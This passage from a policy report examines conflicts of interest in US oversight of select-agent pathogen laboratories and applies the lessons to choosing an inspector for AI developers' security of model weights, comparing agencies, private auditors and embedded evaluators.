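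Its four goals were to keep a skilled workforce, make the two agencies' procedures and inspections consistent, use data on risk to guide the work, and communicate better with laboratories and the public. Two of the changes dealt directly with APHIS's small size. The first was a shared pool of inspectors, which lets the program staff inspections based on availability and expertise. For instance, a CDC microbiologist can check an advanced genetic test at an APHIS laboratory, and an APHIS veterinarian can review how a CDC laboratory handles large animals. The second was a shared database, eFSAP, where laboratories manage their registrations and both agencies see the same records. GAO reported that the program has used eFSAP since 2019 to find where it needs staff and to move them there.

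The agencies also assessed training needs together and developed 12 joint courses for new inspectors and 6 for experienced ones. The strategic plan had scheduled this work for completion by the end of 2019, but GAO dated it to September 2020. The courses should help with the gap in animal training and with inspectors' differing readings of the same rule, if they cover both.

The evidence on workforce planning is weaker. GAO had asked for a joint workforce plan, and it closed the recommendation after APHIS carried out a joint workforce assessment, focused mainly on inspections, and the program completed several other assessments. GAO's account does not describe a finished plan. An assessment can show that the program lacks ventilation engineers, but a plan would also settle which agency hires them and who pays.

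The strategic plan expired in September 2021, but it was still the only one on CDC's list of program reports in July 2026. The agencies may have written another for internal use, but the public cannot tell what the program's current goals are or whether it met the old ones.

### What a merger would remove

Merging the program into either agency would leave that agency inspecting its own laboratories. If Congress moved APHIS's inspectors into CDC, the combined office would have one budget, one training program and enough people to cover every specialty. But it would have to inspect CDC's laboratories, as CDC did from 2003 to 2012, and APHIS would no longer have inspectors to send instead. Moving CDC's inspectors into APHIS would give CDC's laboratories an outside inspector, but APHIS would then have to inspect its own.

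The likely savings from a merger look small compared with this loss. Duplicated management and administration at APHIS probably cost less than 8 percent of the combined budget, and the agencies improved their reports, training and planning without merging. A merged office inside HHS could keep the safeguard by having an outside body inspect the few laboratories that CDC owns, but that body would need its own trained inspectors, which would bring back some of the duplication.

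Closer cooperation can weaken the same safeguard more gradually. The Federal Select Agent Program's plan proposed studying whether one agency could perform some functions for both, to avoid duplicate work. That is efficient at a university, but at a CDC laboratory it could leave APHIS with no one able to check CDC's work. Inspectors who take the same courses and travel together may also find it harder to criticize each other's agencies. GAO asked the program to be both more independent and better coordinated, and these aims conflict at the laboratories that CDC and APHIS own.

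The program could limit the conflict by making sure that each agency can inspect the other's laboratories without help, while still sharing inspectors freely everywhere else. For APHIS, this would mean employing a few specialists in human pathogens whom it would rarely need for its own 37 laboratories. Britain did not face this choice when it merged its oversight of human and animal pathogens, because the agency that took over owned none of the laboratories it inspected.

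## Would an independent agency do better?

An independent agency would remove the conflict of interest at the laboratories that CDC and APHIS own, but it is much less certain to prevent accidents or thefts. Other regulators show that separation is workable, but independence alone would not have caught the Army's anthrax shipments. Most American proposals for a new agency mainly address a different problem, which is that the present rules leave out a lot of risky research.

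### Where other regulators sit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a workplace safety regulator, comes closest to GAO's idea of structural independence. It began overseeing laboratories that handle pathogens after a smallpox outbreak in 1978, and it owns none of them. Its chief executive answers to the department responsible for work and pensions, and its board includes representatives of industry and trade unions. HSE officials told GAO that this position gives the agency control over its budget and staffing. The program's inspectors lack that control because CDC and APHIS set their budgets.

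In 2007 a British laboratory accidentally released foot-and-mouth disease virus into the environment. The ministry for farming and the environment then oversaw work with animal pathogens. After the accident, HSE took over inspections in 2008 and licensing in 2015, and Britain rewrote its rules on animal pathogens to make them more like its rules on human pathogens. Officials and laboratory representatives told GAO that the change strengthened oversight and gave laboratories a single agency to deal with. But the officials were judging their own reform, and because Britain changed both the regulator and the rules, we can't tell from their account which change mattered more.

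Britain still divides the work, but differently from the United States. HSE inspects for safety, while the National Counter Terrorism Security Office oversees security for a smaller set of pathogens through specialist police advisers. The advisers visit less often than HSE and have no set schedule. HSE trains them, shares information with them and sometimes joins them on inspections.

The standard example of separating a regulator from a promoter is the American nuclear industry. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a separate regulator, in response to growing criticism that the two jobs were in basic conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict was wider than CDC's because it promoted the whole industry and so had a stake in every plant it regulated, while CDC and APHIS own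 only a few of the laboratories they inspect. Moving their inspections to a separate agency today would remove the conflict at those few laboratories but change the regulator for all 230.

Canada's regulator, the Public Health Agency of Canada, is in the same position as CDC when CDC inspects the National Institutes of Health. The Canadian agency answers to the health minister, who is also responsible for some of the laboratories it regulates. Canadian officials told GAO that they knew about the issue and tried to hold those laboratories to the same rules as everyone else. This assurance offers less protection than the American rule that another department's inspectors lead the inspection.

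Switzerland addressed a similar conflict without building a new agency. Its regulator also shares a department with some laboratories, and one laboratory was in the regulator's own chain of command. Switzerland permanently transferred the inspection of that laboratory to another jurisdiction.

### What separation leaves unsolved

The Army laboratory that shipped live anthrax did not belong to CDC or APHIS, or to either agency's department. The program was therefore independent of the laboratory in GAO's sense, but it still missed the problem for 12 years, very likely because its inspectors did not verify how the laboratory killed the bacteria. An inspector with no loyalty to the laboratory might be more likely to report a flaw that the checklist covers, but would still miss one that it leaves out.

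Separation doesn't guarantee equal punishment either. HSE cannot fine or prosecute other Crown bodies, which are parts of the British government, although it can take other enforcement action against them. The result is similar in the United States, where HHS's inspector general has chosen not to fine federal laboratories. If Congress wanted an independent agency to treat federal and private laboratories alike, it would have to write that requirement into the law creating the agency.

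An independent regulator can also be short of inspectors. HSE told GAO that it lacked the resources to visit every laboratory at the second-highest level of containment, so it chose which ones to visit based on risk. The table compares the three systems using GAO's figures from 2016 and 2017.

| | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 434 high-containment | 63 high-containment | 276 registered, most of them high-containment |
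| Pathogens covered | Hazardous human and animal pathogens | Thousands of human pathogens and some animal ones | 66 listed agents and toxins |
| Visits at the highest biosafety level | At least yearly | At least yearly | Yearly, as a goal |
| Visits at the next level | Chosen by risk | Every three years, as a goal | At least every three years |
| Link between regulator and laboratories | Owns none | Shares a department with some | Owns some |

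Britain has the most independent of these regulators, but a British laboratory at the second-highest level could go longer without a safety inspection than an American one. Whether that is a weakness depends on how well HSE judges risk. HSE considers which pathogens a laboratory uses, how it uses them and what an accident could do. Skipping a low-risk laboratory gives inspectors more time for a dangerous one.

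A separate agency may also grow too close to the industry it regulates, a problem political scientists call regulatory capture. Most of CDC's inspectors once worked in select agent laboratories, and a new agency would have to recruit from the same small field.

The NRC's resident inspectors show both the benefit and the risk of working close to an industry. The NRC stations at least two at each commercial nuclear power plant, where they can visit the control room, read logbooks, and watch tests and repairs every day. They can see how staff work on an ordinary day, which a visitor with a checklist may miss. But they also spend years beside the same staff and may come to trust them too much.

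The NRC monitors this risk. Its reactor office measures inspectors' objectivity and independence as part of a yearly assessment of its own oversight. GAO describes the measures but not the results, so they are evidence that the NRC takes the problem seriously, but not that it has solved it.

The program could staff resident inspectors only at the most dangerous laboratories. Placing two at each of the eight laboratories registered at the highest biosafety level would take 16 people, or about 30 percent of the 55 inspectors the two agencies would have had in August 2017 if every APHIS position had been filled. Placing two at each of the 230 registered laboratories would take 460. The NRC also places resident inspectors selectively, with one at each plant that makes fuel from highly enriched uranium and none at sites that handle lower-risk nuclear material. It inspects only a fraction of those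 lower-risk sites in a given year.

CDC and APHIS could post resident inspectors without leaving their departments, so the case for resident inspectors is not really an argument for a new agency. The Netherlands has a cheaper version of resident inspection. Because a regulator can't be on site every day, Dutch regulators review the credentials of each laboratory's own biosafety officer and accredit those who qualify. But the officer works for the laboratory, and the accreditation covers only genetically modified organisms and currently has no expiry date.

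### Evidence on accidents

The best evidence for independence would be fewer accidents under independent regulators. GAO's comparison describes how the foreign systems work but does not rank them by accidents. It cites a January 2017 White House report, which found that the chemical, nuclear and airline industries had greatly reduced the number and severity of incidents. But that report credited oversight focused on the risk of each activity. The program could adopt that focus without moving to an independent agency. Canada's regulator uses it while sharing a department with some of the laboratories it oversees.

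Evidence is thin even for the rules that inspectors enforce. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Texas A&M University, calls for a new agency to enforce more requirements. Yet it acknowledges that most existing requirements came from judgement and experience, not systematic study, and that some may do little good for their cost.

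Accidents are hard to count across countries because laboratories report them under different rules. In Canada, prosecutors generally cannot use what people report about an accident in a later criminal case against them, so more reports from Canada might reflect more honesty rather than more accidents. The molecular biologist Alina Chan, who called for an independent regulator in the *New York Times* in August 2026, cited a review that found about 300 laboratory infections from 2000 to 2021. The true number is probably higher because reporting is voluntary, according to *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article on the advocacy news site The Defender.

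Even perfect reporting might not settle the question, because serious accidents are rare. Laboratories under CDC's oversight reported one incident that made someone ill from 2013 through 2015, or about 0.33 a year. Suppose that an independent regulator halves the rate per laboratory. Britain's 434 laboratories would then have about 0.26 a year. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of such incidents expected in the two countries over the whole study, then an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent threshold, requires roughly:

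1/a + 1/b ≤ 0.061

After *T* years, *a* is 0.33*T* and *b* is 0.26*T*, so the condition holds only after about 110 years. A rate based on one incident is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were five times higher, the comparison would take more than 20 years. Minor incidents are common enough to compare sooner, but their counts depend heavily on what laboratories choose to report.

For now, the argument for independence rests mostly on principle and public trust. People who live near a CDC laboratory have good reason to want someone outside the CDC to inspect it, even if nobody can prove that this would make the laboratory safer.

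### American proposals for a new body

Proposals for a new body go back at least to 2009. GAO had found that the number of high-containment laboratories was growing and that oversight was duplicative, fragmented and dependent on self-policing. It recommended that the government identify a single entity to determine how many such laboratories the country needed, what combined risk they posed and what kind of oversight they required. These are planning tasks that an existing department could have done. Recommendations in a 2015 White House memorandum would have addressed the number of laboratories if agencies had carried them out.

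Snyder and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for an independent regulator. The regulator would take over the select agent program, import permits for human and animal pathogens, and the review of experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to start a pandemic. It would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Snyder and colleagues count at least eight federal programs that now share this work.

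The authority would set rules for high-risk research regardless of who funds it. That would close the gap in oversight of privately funded work on pathogens not on the select agent list. A 2023 study cited by the Congressional Research Service estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens may take place in the private sector.

Snyder and colleagues propose that the authority treat most violations as chances to learn, but immediately penalize recklessness or intentional wrongdoing. A separate office would advise laboratories and give legal protection to those that followed its advice. Separating advisers from inspectors makes sense because a laboratory may hesitate to describe a problem to someone who can punish it. Laboratories could also appeal decisions to a board that included outside experts.

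Two details weaken the paper's case for independence. It praises Switzerland, Canada and Britain for having more cohesive oversight than the United States, but GAO found that the Swiss and Canadian regulators share a department with some of their laboratories. Under the paper's proposal, CDC and the National Institutes of Health would still write the standard biosafety manual and the guidelines on genetic research, though the authority would oversee both documents. Inspectors rely heavily on both, so agencies that own laboratories would still draft much of what inspectors check for.

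In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members included four sitting members of Congress, also called for consolidation. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says the commission unanimously recommended a "consolidated, dedicated" capability to support responsible innovation and prevent misuse. That wording could describe either a new agency or a stronger office within an existing one.

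President Trump's executive order of May 5, 2025 gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace the rules on risky experiments, and told it to develop a strategy for research that isn't federally funded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The resulting policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports. A project that might fall under the ban can receive funding only after a government-wide independent third-party body has reviewed it.

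This introduces independence at the funding stage. The reviewers help decide whether an experiment should receive money, while select agent inspectors check how a laboratory handles the agents it already has. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill before Congress, would similarly create a board to review funding for high-risk research. An earlier version made the board's decisions binding on funding agencies. Neither the policy nor the bill would change who inspects CDC's laboratories. The new policy also had a mixed reception, and even some scientists who favor tighter rules feared that its vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

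A bill in Congress could lead to a new agency, though it would not create one. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar on January 29, would give the same White House office 90 days to assess all federal biosafety and biosecurity oversight and write a plan to improve it. The office would then have to tell Congress which powers belong together and whether combining them requires a new entity. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) describes the bill as a practical first step, inspired in part by the commission.

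The assessment might favor the existing agencies. The White House office would work with whichever agencies it considered relevant, presumably including CDC and APHIS, which could lose powers. The office would have to start carrying out its plan within 90 days, but only through steps that existing law allows. The 2002 act gives authority over select agents to HHS and USDA, so moving the program to a new agency would need another act of Congress.

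The rest of the bill concerns synthetic DNA. The Commerce Department would write screening rules for the companies that sell it and check compliance through audits and adversarial tests at random intervals. In the adversarial tests, testers try to get past a company's screening, which shows directly whether the safeguard works.

The most recent design came from the Federation of American Scientists in June 2026. It lists seven requirements for any new institution:

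1. It identifies threats before choosing the tools to deal with them.
2. It draws on many sectors, and no single sector has undue influence over what counts as a threat.
3. It covers privately funded research and every stage from early experiments to use.
4. It can create new kinds of rules and tools.
5. It tests them before using them widely.
6. It stays responsible until they are in place.
7. It keeps updating them, as programmers update software.

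The seven requirements are a good answer to rules that go out of date. The paper observes that a fixed list of pathogens encourages scientists to think work on anything else raises no security concerns. But none of the requirements forbids the institution from owning laboratories it regulates, so CDC could in theory meet all seven and still have the conflict that GAO criticized. The Federation also suggests that such an agency would have had DNA screening in place within 18 months, whereas basic oversight has taken two decades, but it gives no example of a comparable agency working that fast.

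The proposals differ just as much in where the new body would sit and what it could do.

| Proposal | Home | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | A single entity, not necessarily new | Planning and assessing risk | Not fully carried out by October 2017 |
| Texas A&M, January 2025 | New agency reporting to the President | Set rules, register and inspect laboratories, impose penalties | White paper |
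| Biotechnology commission, April 2025 | Open, in the Federation's account | Open, in the Federation's account | Partly inspired the 2026 bill |
| Executive order, May 2025 | White House science office, with the funding agencies | Withdraw funding and bar recipients for up to five years | Policy issued in July 2026, with agency guidance due by about late November |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, January 2026 | Commerce for DNA screening, White House science office for the review | Lawsuits over DNA screening, with damages of up to $750,000 for a company | In a Senate committee in mid-June 2026 |
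| Federation of American Scientists, June 2026 | Left to political negotiation | Create and test new rules, including for private research | Briefing paper |

The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the legislative tracker wtfvote.us records no later step (*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). On September 24, 2026, the biotechnology commission announced two more bills, which would make the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency responsible for protecting biotechnology data and infrastructure (National Law Review, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*). These bills don't deal with laboratory inspections, so they are weak evidence that the commission has given up on consolidation, but they suggest that its members find it easier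 to add duties to an existing agency than to create a new one.

### The case for a new agency, step by step

The argument from independence has five steps:

1. CDC and APHIS have a conflict of interest at the laboratories they own.
2. The conflict makes oversight of those laboratories worse.
3. A separate agency would remove the conflict without creating one just as bad.
4. Smaller changes would not be enough.
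5. The improvement would be worth the cost.

Nobody seriously disputes that the conflict exists, but it is uncertain whether it has made oversight worse. The failure to refer two incidents at HHS laboratories in 2014 is the best evidence that it has, but that is only two cases. A supporter of a new agency could fairly reply that leniency leaves little evidence, and that CDC and APHIS control most of the records that would reveal it. That is a reason for caution about concluding either way, and for an outside review of those records, which would cost far less than a new agency.

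A separate agency would remove the conflict of interest that arises because CDC and APHIS own laboratories that the program regulates. Its inspectors would not depend on either agency for their budgets or promotions, and it would have no laboratories for another agency to inspect in return. Inspectors could still become too close to the laboratories, but the program already has that problem, and separation would probably not make it much worse. Separation would also allow the two agencies' inspection offices to merge, which they cannot safely do now, because a single office could then inspect every laboratory without owning any.

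It is harder to show that smaller changes would fail. APHIS could hire enough specialists in human pathogens to inspect CDC's laboratories without CDC's help. The agencies could extend cross-inspection so that APHIS led visits to the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration, which would remove the conflict within HHS. Both changes would cost much less than a new agency. Congress could also let CDC act without APHIS when it inspects APHIS laboratories that hold only USDA agents.

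Even if cross-inspection were strengthened, CDC and APHIS would still be judging each other. The Swiss approach would solve that by having a third body inspect the few laboratories the two agencies own. Federal agencies hold 13 percent of registrations and about 30 percent of access approvals. If the third body needed a matching share of the 55 inspectors, that would be 7 to 17 inspectors to cover every federal laboratory, and fewer to cover only those that CDC and APHIS own.

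Such a small office would have the same trouble as APHIS finding specialists for every subject, so it would probably have to borrow some. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security already have trained inspectors, but both also own or fund laboratories that the program inspects, so borrowing from them would again risk mutual leniency. Britain's and Canada's regulators might lend inspectors for particular visits if security rules allowed it.

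A full move would have manageable drawbacks. CDC and APHIS say their inspectors benefit from having scientists nearby. HSE gets similar help from outside expert committees. It generally consults them about science rather than regulation, because it expects its own inspectors to know the rules and biosafety. France and Germany also have such committees. A committee will usually be slower than a colleague in the same building, but a new agency could also sign an agreement to consult CDC's scientists about laboratories that CDC doesn't own.

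The two components of the program spent about $26.5 million in fiscal 2016, and a new agency would need at least that much in today's money. It would also have to pay for lawyers, computer systems and emergency support that the host agencies now help provide. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of the present system argue extra requirements could raise the cost of research, and that some people fear this would drive research overseas. This objection doesn't apply to moving the same inspectors to a new agency, which would add no requirements, but it does apply to the Texas A&M plan, which would regulate many more laboratories. Snyder and colleagues answer that Switzerland, Canada and Britain match or exceed American research productivity under tighter systems. This shows that strong research and tighter oversight can exist together, though many other things affect productivity.

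Disruption may be the largest short-term drawback. If a quarter of the 55 inspectors decided not to move, the new agency would have to replace about 14 people, and each replacement would need six months to a year of training before leading an inspection. Even if the agency hired them all on the first day, it would lose the equivalent of 7 to 14 inspectors for a year, or 13 to 25 percent of its capacity. The low end is close to the fall in inspections in 2025, the year of the funding lapse. A gradual transfer would help, as when HSE took over responsibility for animal pathogens in stages between 2008 and 2015.

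If independence is the only goal, having a third body inspect the few conflicted laboratories looks better than creating a new agency to inspect all of them. It would remove the same conflict at a fraction of the cost and leave about 200 other laboratories with the inspectors they know. The case for a new agency is stronger if Congress also wants to regulate private research and pathogens that are not on the select agent list. CDC and APHIS would then need new laws, more inspectors and different expertise anyway, so starting a separate agency would add less to the cost. Canada's regulator has such wide coverage without being independent, but Congress would have little reason to give CDC power over many more laboratories while leaving it in charge of inspecting other parts of its own department.

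## Who could inspect AI developers' protection of model weights without a conflict of interest?

CDC inspected itself until 2012. A government agency that inspected frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, would usually avoid that conflict because the developers are private. The government would be inspecting itself only where a government body holds model weights, and at least one already does. The more common risk is that the inspector wants the industry to succeed, depends on its products or needs its fees. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, appears to have the fewest of these conflicts among existing bodies, but it has no power to inspect AI developers and probably has too few AI specialists to do it well.

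### Weights in government hands

The clearest case is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network that year and was running OpenAI's o3 model by August 28. NNSA (2025) described Venado as a shared resource for its laboratories and said the partnership would also help Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

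A computer needs a copy of the weights to run a model, so Los Alamos has almost certainly held OpenAI weights since 2025, whoever legally owns them. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which makes that copy less valuable to a thief. But NNSA planned another AI machine at Los Alamos for 2026, so the government may come to hold more copies, including copies of newer models. The arrangement also limits who could review weight security from outside. Sandia studied risk assessment for the select agent program, but it would not be a neutral choice to do the same for weight security, because its scientists use the weights at Los Alamos.

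Some defense and intelligence agencies probably hold model weights themselves, but the evidence for this is less direct. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that national security agencies were already using versions of its Claude models built for classified work. An agency can run such a model on its own computers or in a cloud company's classified data center, in which case the cloud company stores the weights.

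Laws written for AI companies can fail to cover copies of model weights held by government bodies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 law, requires audits of large AI developers. Unlike the 2002 act on select agents, it leaves government bodies out of its definition of a "person". A state would struggle to regulate a federal weapons laboratory anyway, so only a federal rule could cover these copies.

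### Four conflicts of interest

An inspector has a *holding* conflict if its department has secret weights of its own to protect. Any standard it enforces on developers could embarrass colleagues who fail to meet it. CDC and APHIS have this conflict at their own laboratories. Weights that anyone can download do not create the conflict, because nobody needs to steal them.

A *promotion* conflict arises when the inspecting agency also has the job of helping the AI industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same kind of conflict over nuclear power, which it both promoted and regulated until Congress split it up in 1974.

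An agency has a *purchase* conflict if it depends on a developer's products, because a penalty that interrupted the developer's service would also disrupt the agency's work. Almost every office will soon use some commercial AI, so this conflict is a matter of degree. It is slight if the agency could switch to a competitor within days, and serious if it has built classified systems around one company's model.

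Finally, a *payment* conflict arises when the developer hires the inspector and can choose a different one next time. The select agent program does not have this problem, because its inspectors are government employees. A private auditor would pass GAO's test of structural independence, since it is separate from the company it audits, but it might still be lenient with a client it wanted to keep.

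These four categories are inferred from the select agent record and are not an established framework. The published comparisons of select agents and AI cited earlier cover background checks and access records, and do not settle who should inspect.

Promotion and purchase conflicts are probably milder for weight security than they were for nuclear safety. An official who wants American AI companies to win does not want China to copy their models, and a defense agency does not want an enemy to study the model it relies on. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 as reducing burdensome regulation while protecting American intellectual property from theft. But promotion and security conflict when good security requires sacrifices. An official who promotes the industry may accept a weak security plan if a better one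 would delay a model by three months, and an agency that buys a model may hesitate to suspend its supplier.

### The candidates compared

The ratings in this table are also inferences, drawn from each body's mandate and what is known about its use of AI.

| Candidate | Holding | Promotion | Purchase | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce) | None known | Strong: it is the industry's main contact in government | Slight | None |
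| Energy Department | Yes, at Los Alamos | Some: it wants an American lead in AI | Strong: its laboratories use OpenAI models widely | None |
| Defense and intelligence agencies | Likely, on classified networks | Some: the intelligence director leads the AI task force | Strong: large contracts and classified uses | None |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | None known | Slight: it relies on companies' goodwill | Slight | None |
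| New regulator | None, if the law forbids it | None, if the law gives it one job | Slight | None, if the law sets the fees |
| Private auditors | None | None | Slight | Strong: the developer hires them |
| Embedded evaluators | None known | None | Slight | Some: the developer picks them and controls access |

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. The department made the center the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI and told it to reach voluntary agreements with developers. It also asked the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That duty would make it awkward for the center to enforce strict rules on American developers.

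Pressure from industry has already affected government review of AI models. A draft of the June 2026 executive order proposed giving the government 90 days to examine powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounts that President Trump postponed signing the order after the industry objected, and that the final version allows 30 days. That review is voluntary and concerns what models can do, not how developers guard them. But an inspector who told a company to delay a release until it had fixed its security would face the same objections.

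The Energy Department knows a great deal about guarding secrets from foreign governments. It also inherited much of the Atomic Energy Commission's research and weapons work. As an inspector of weight security, Energy has every conflict of interest except payment. Energy's NNSA reported that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI models for hundreds of applications, and presented the partnership as a way to keep America's competitive advantage in AI. If Energy inspected the copy of the model weights at Los Alamos, the inspector and the laboratory would belong to the same department, much as CDC and the National Institutes of Health do when CDC inspects NIH.

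Defense and intelligence agencies probably know the most about how foreign spies would try to steal weights, but they are also major customers of AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The intelligence agencies have also acquired a policy role. On October 4, 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to make its recommendations. Clayton said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the goal is to make sure "we continue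 to win" and do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force can reasonably weigh both aims because it doesn't inspect anyone. But an inspection office that reported to Clayton would answer to someone responsible for both winning and doing so responsibly.

CISA's job is to defend civilian federal networks and help the owners of power stations, hospitals and other critical infrastructure protect themselves. It has no mission to promote AI, and there is no public sign that its parent department, Homeland Security, holds a frontier developer's weights. CISA also has experience as a regulator, having inspected security at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that authority lapse in July 2023.

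A drawback of choosing CISA is that other companies might share less with it if it began penalizing AI developers. Most of its work with companies is voluntary, and they tell it about break-ins partly because it doesn't punish them. CISA could reduce this risk by keeping its inspectors separate from the staff who help victims of attacks. The lapse in 2023 shows that Congress should not give an inspection program an expiry date if it wants inspections to continue.

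A new regulator could avoid most of the conflicts by design, but it would need an act of Congress and a budget. It could be small, because few companies train the most capable models. Six companies signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026, so placing two resident inspectors at each would take 12 people, though companies that store weights in several places would need more. An office that small would have the same trouble as APHIS finding a specialist in every subject. It would help to place the office inside a larger agency that has no weights and no duty to promote AI, such as CISA.

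### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

The United States has so far moved toward private auditors. Illinois requires them, California will register them, and the White House accord commits its signatories to using them. All three let the developer choose its auditor.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks | The developer | The company, unless another law decides | The developer |
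| Who pays | The developer, regardless of the result | Normally the company | The developer |
| Who can dismiss | No rule, so in practice the developer | No rule, but the state can strike off an auditor for violations | No rule, so in practice the developer |
| Is weight security covered? | Yes, for unreleased weights | Not named | Not named |

Illinois's law was the only one in the country to require third-party audits of AI developers when DLA Piper (2026) reviewed it in July. Starting in 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the findings.

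The ban on fees tied to findings removes the crudest form of the payment conflict but leaves the main one. Suppose that an auditor makes a profit of *m* a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for *n* more years, and that a critical report raises the chance of losing it by *x*. On average, the report costs the auditor:

*x* × *n* × *m*

If an auditor earns a profit of $1 million a year from a developer, has five years of that work left, and honest reporting raises its risk of dismissal by 40 percentage points, honesty costs it an expected $2 million. The developer can legally impose that cost by hiring another auditor the next year. Auditors' reputations also give them a reason to be honest, but a firm with perhaps six possible clients cannot easily replace one.

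The Illinois audit covers weight security, because each developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. But the auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which set no minimum level of security, so a developer could pass by writing a weak plan and following it. Federal inspectors left a similar gap when they let laboratories judge for themselves whether their methods for killing anthrax worked.

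The state may learn little from the audit. The developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the state a redacted copy too. It may redact material to protect its own cybersecurity, so findings about weight security are among the easiest to black out. DLA Piper noted that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected officials to obtain some full copies, though, because it exempted those copies from public records requests.

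The act's definition of a reportable incident includes the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model might therefore have no duty under that provision to tell Illinois. The select agent program, by contrast, requires a laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax bacteria to report the loss immediately, even if no one has fallen ill.

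California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 along with SB 813, which establishes how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. By January 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI controls needed for compliance with California law must join a public registry. Under the bill's text, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or have an interest that would compromise their judgement, but a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. Accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the rules.

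California can use this power to remove a bad auditor, but the power doesn't stop a developer from replacing a good auditor with a more lenient one. Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version of the bill barred this for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars people from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work at the developer a week after it ends.

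The White House accord is weaker still, because it is voluntary. The six companies that signed it on September 29, 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai (2026) disclosed in *Schellman CEO* that her firm sells the kind of service she was discussing, so she has a stake in the answer.

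The accord's controls concern how models behave. They include monitoring models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and making sure models do not hack into other systems. A company could meet all of these controls while protecting its weights poorly.

On December 3, the accord's signers agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by the end of January to review compliance. Managers would have less influence over the auditors if these committees hired and dismissed them. But the directors would still have a duty to the company and might prefer a report that drew little attention.

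In his October interview with CNBC, Kupor raised the possibility of third-party security audits reported to company boards, while the government keeps the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk. The government's role would add the public check that the accord lacks. Congress may also act, since two legislators have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that addresses independent audits.

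### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators with that access would see more than they could in any annual audit, much as resident inspectors see more of a nuclear plant than visitors do.

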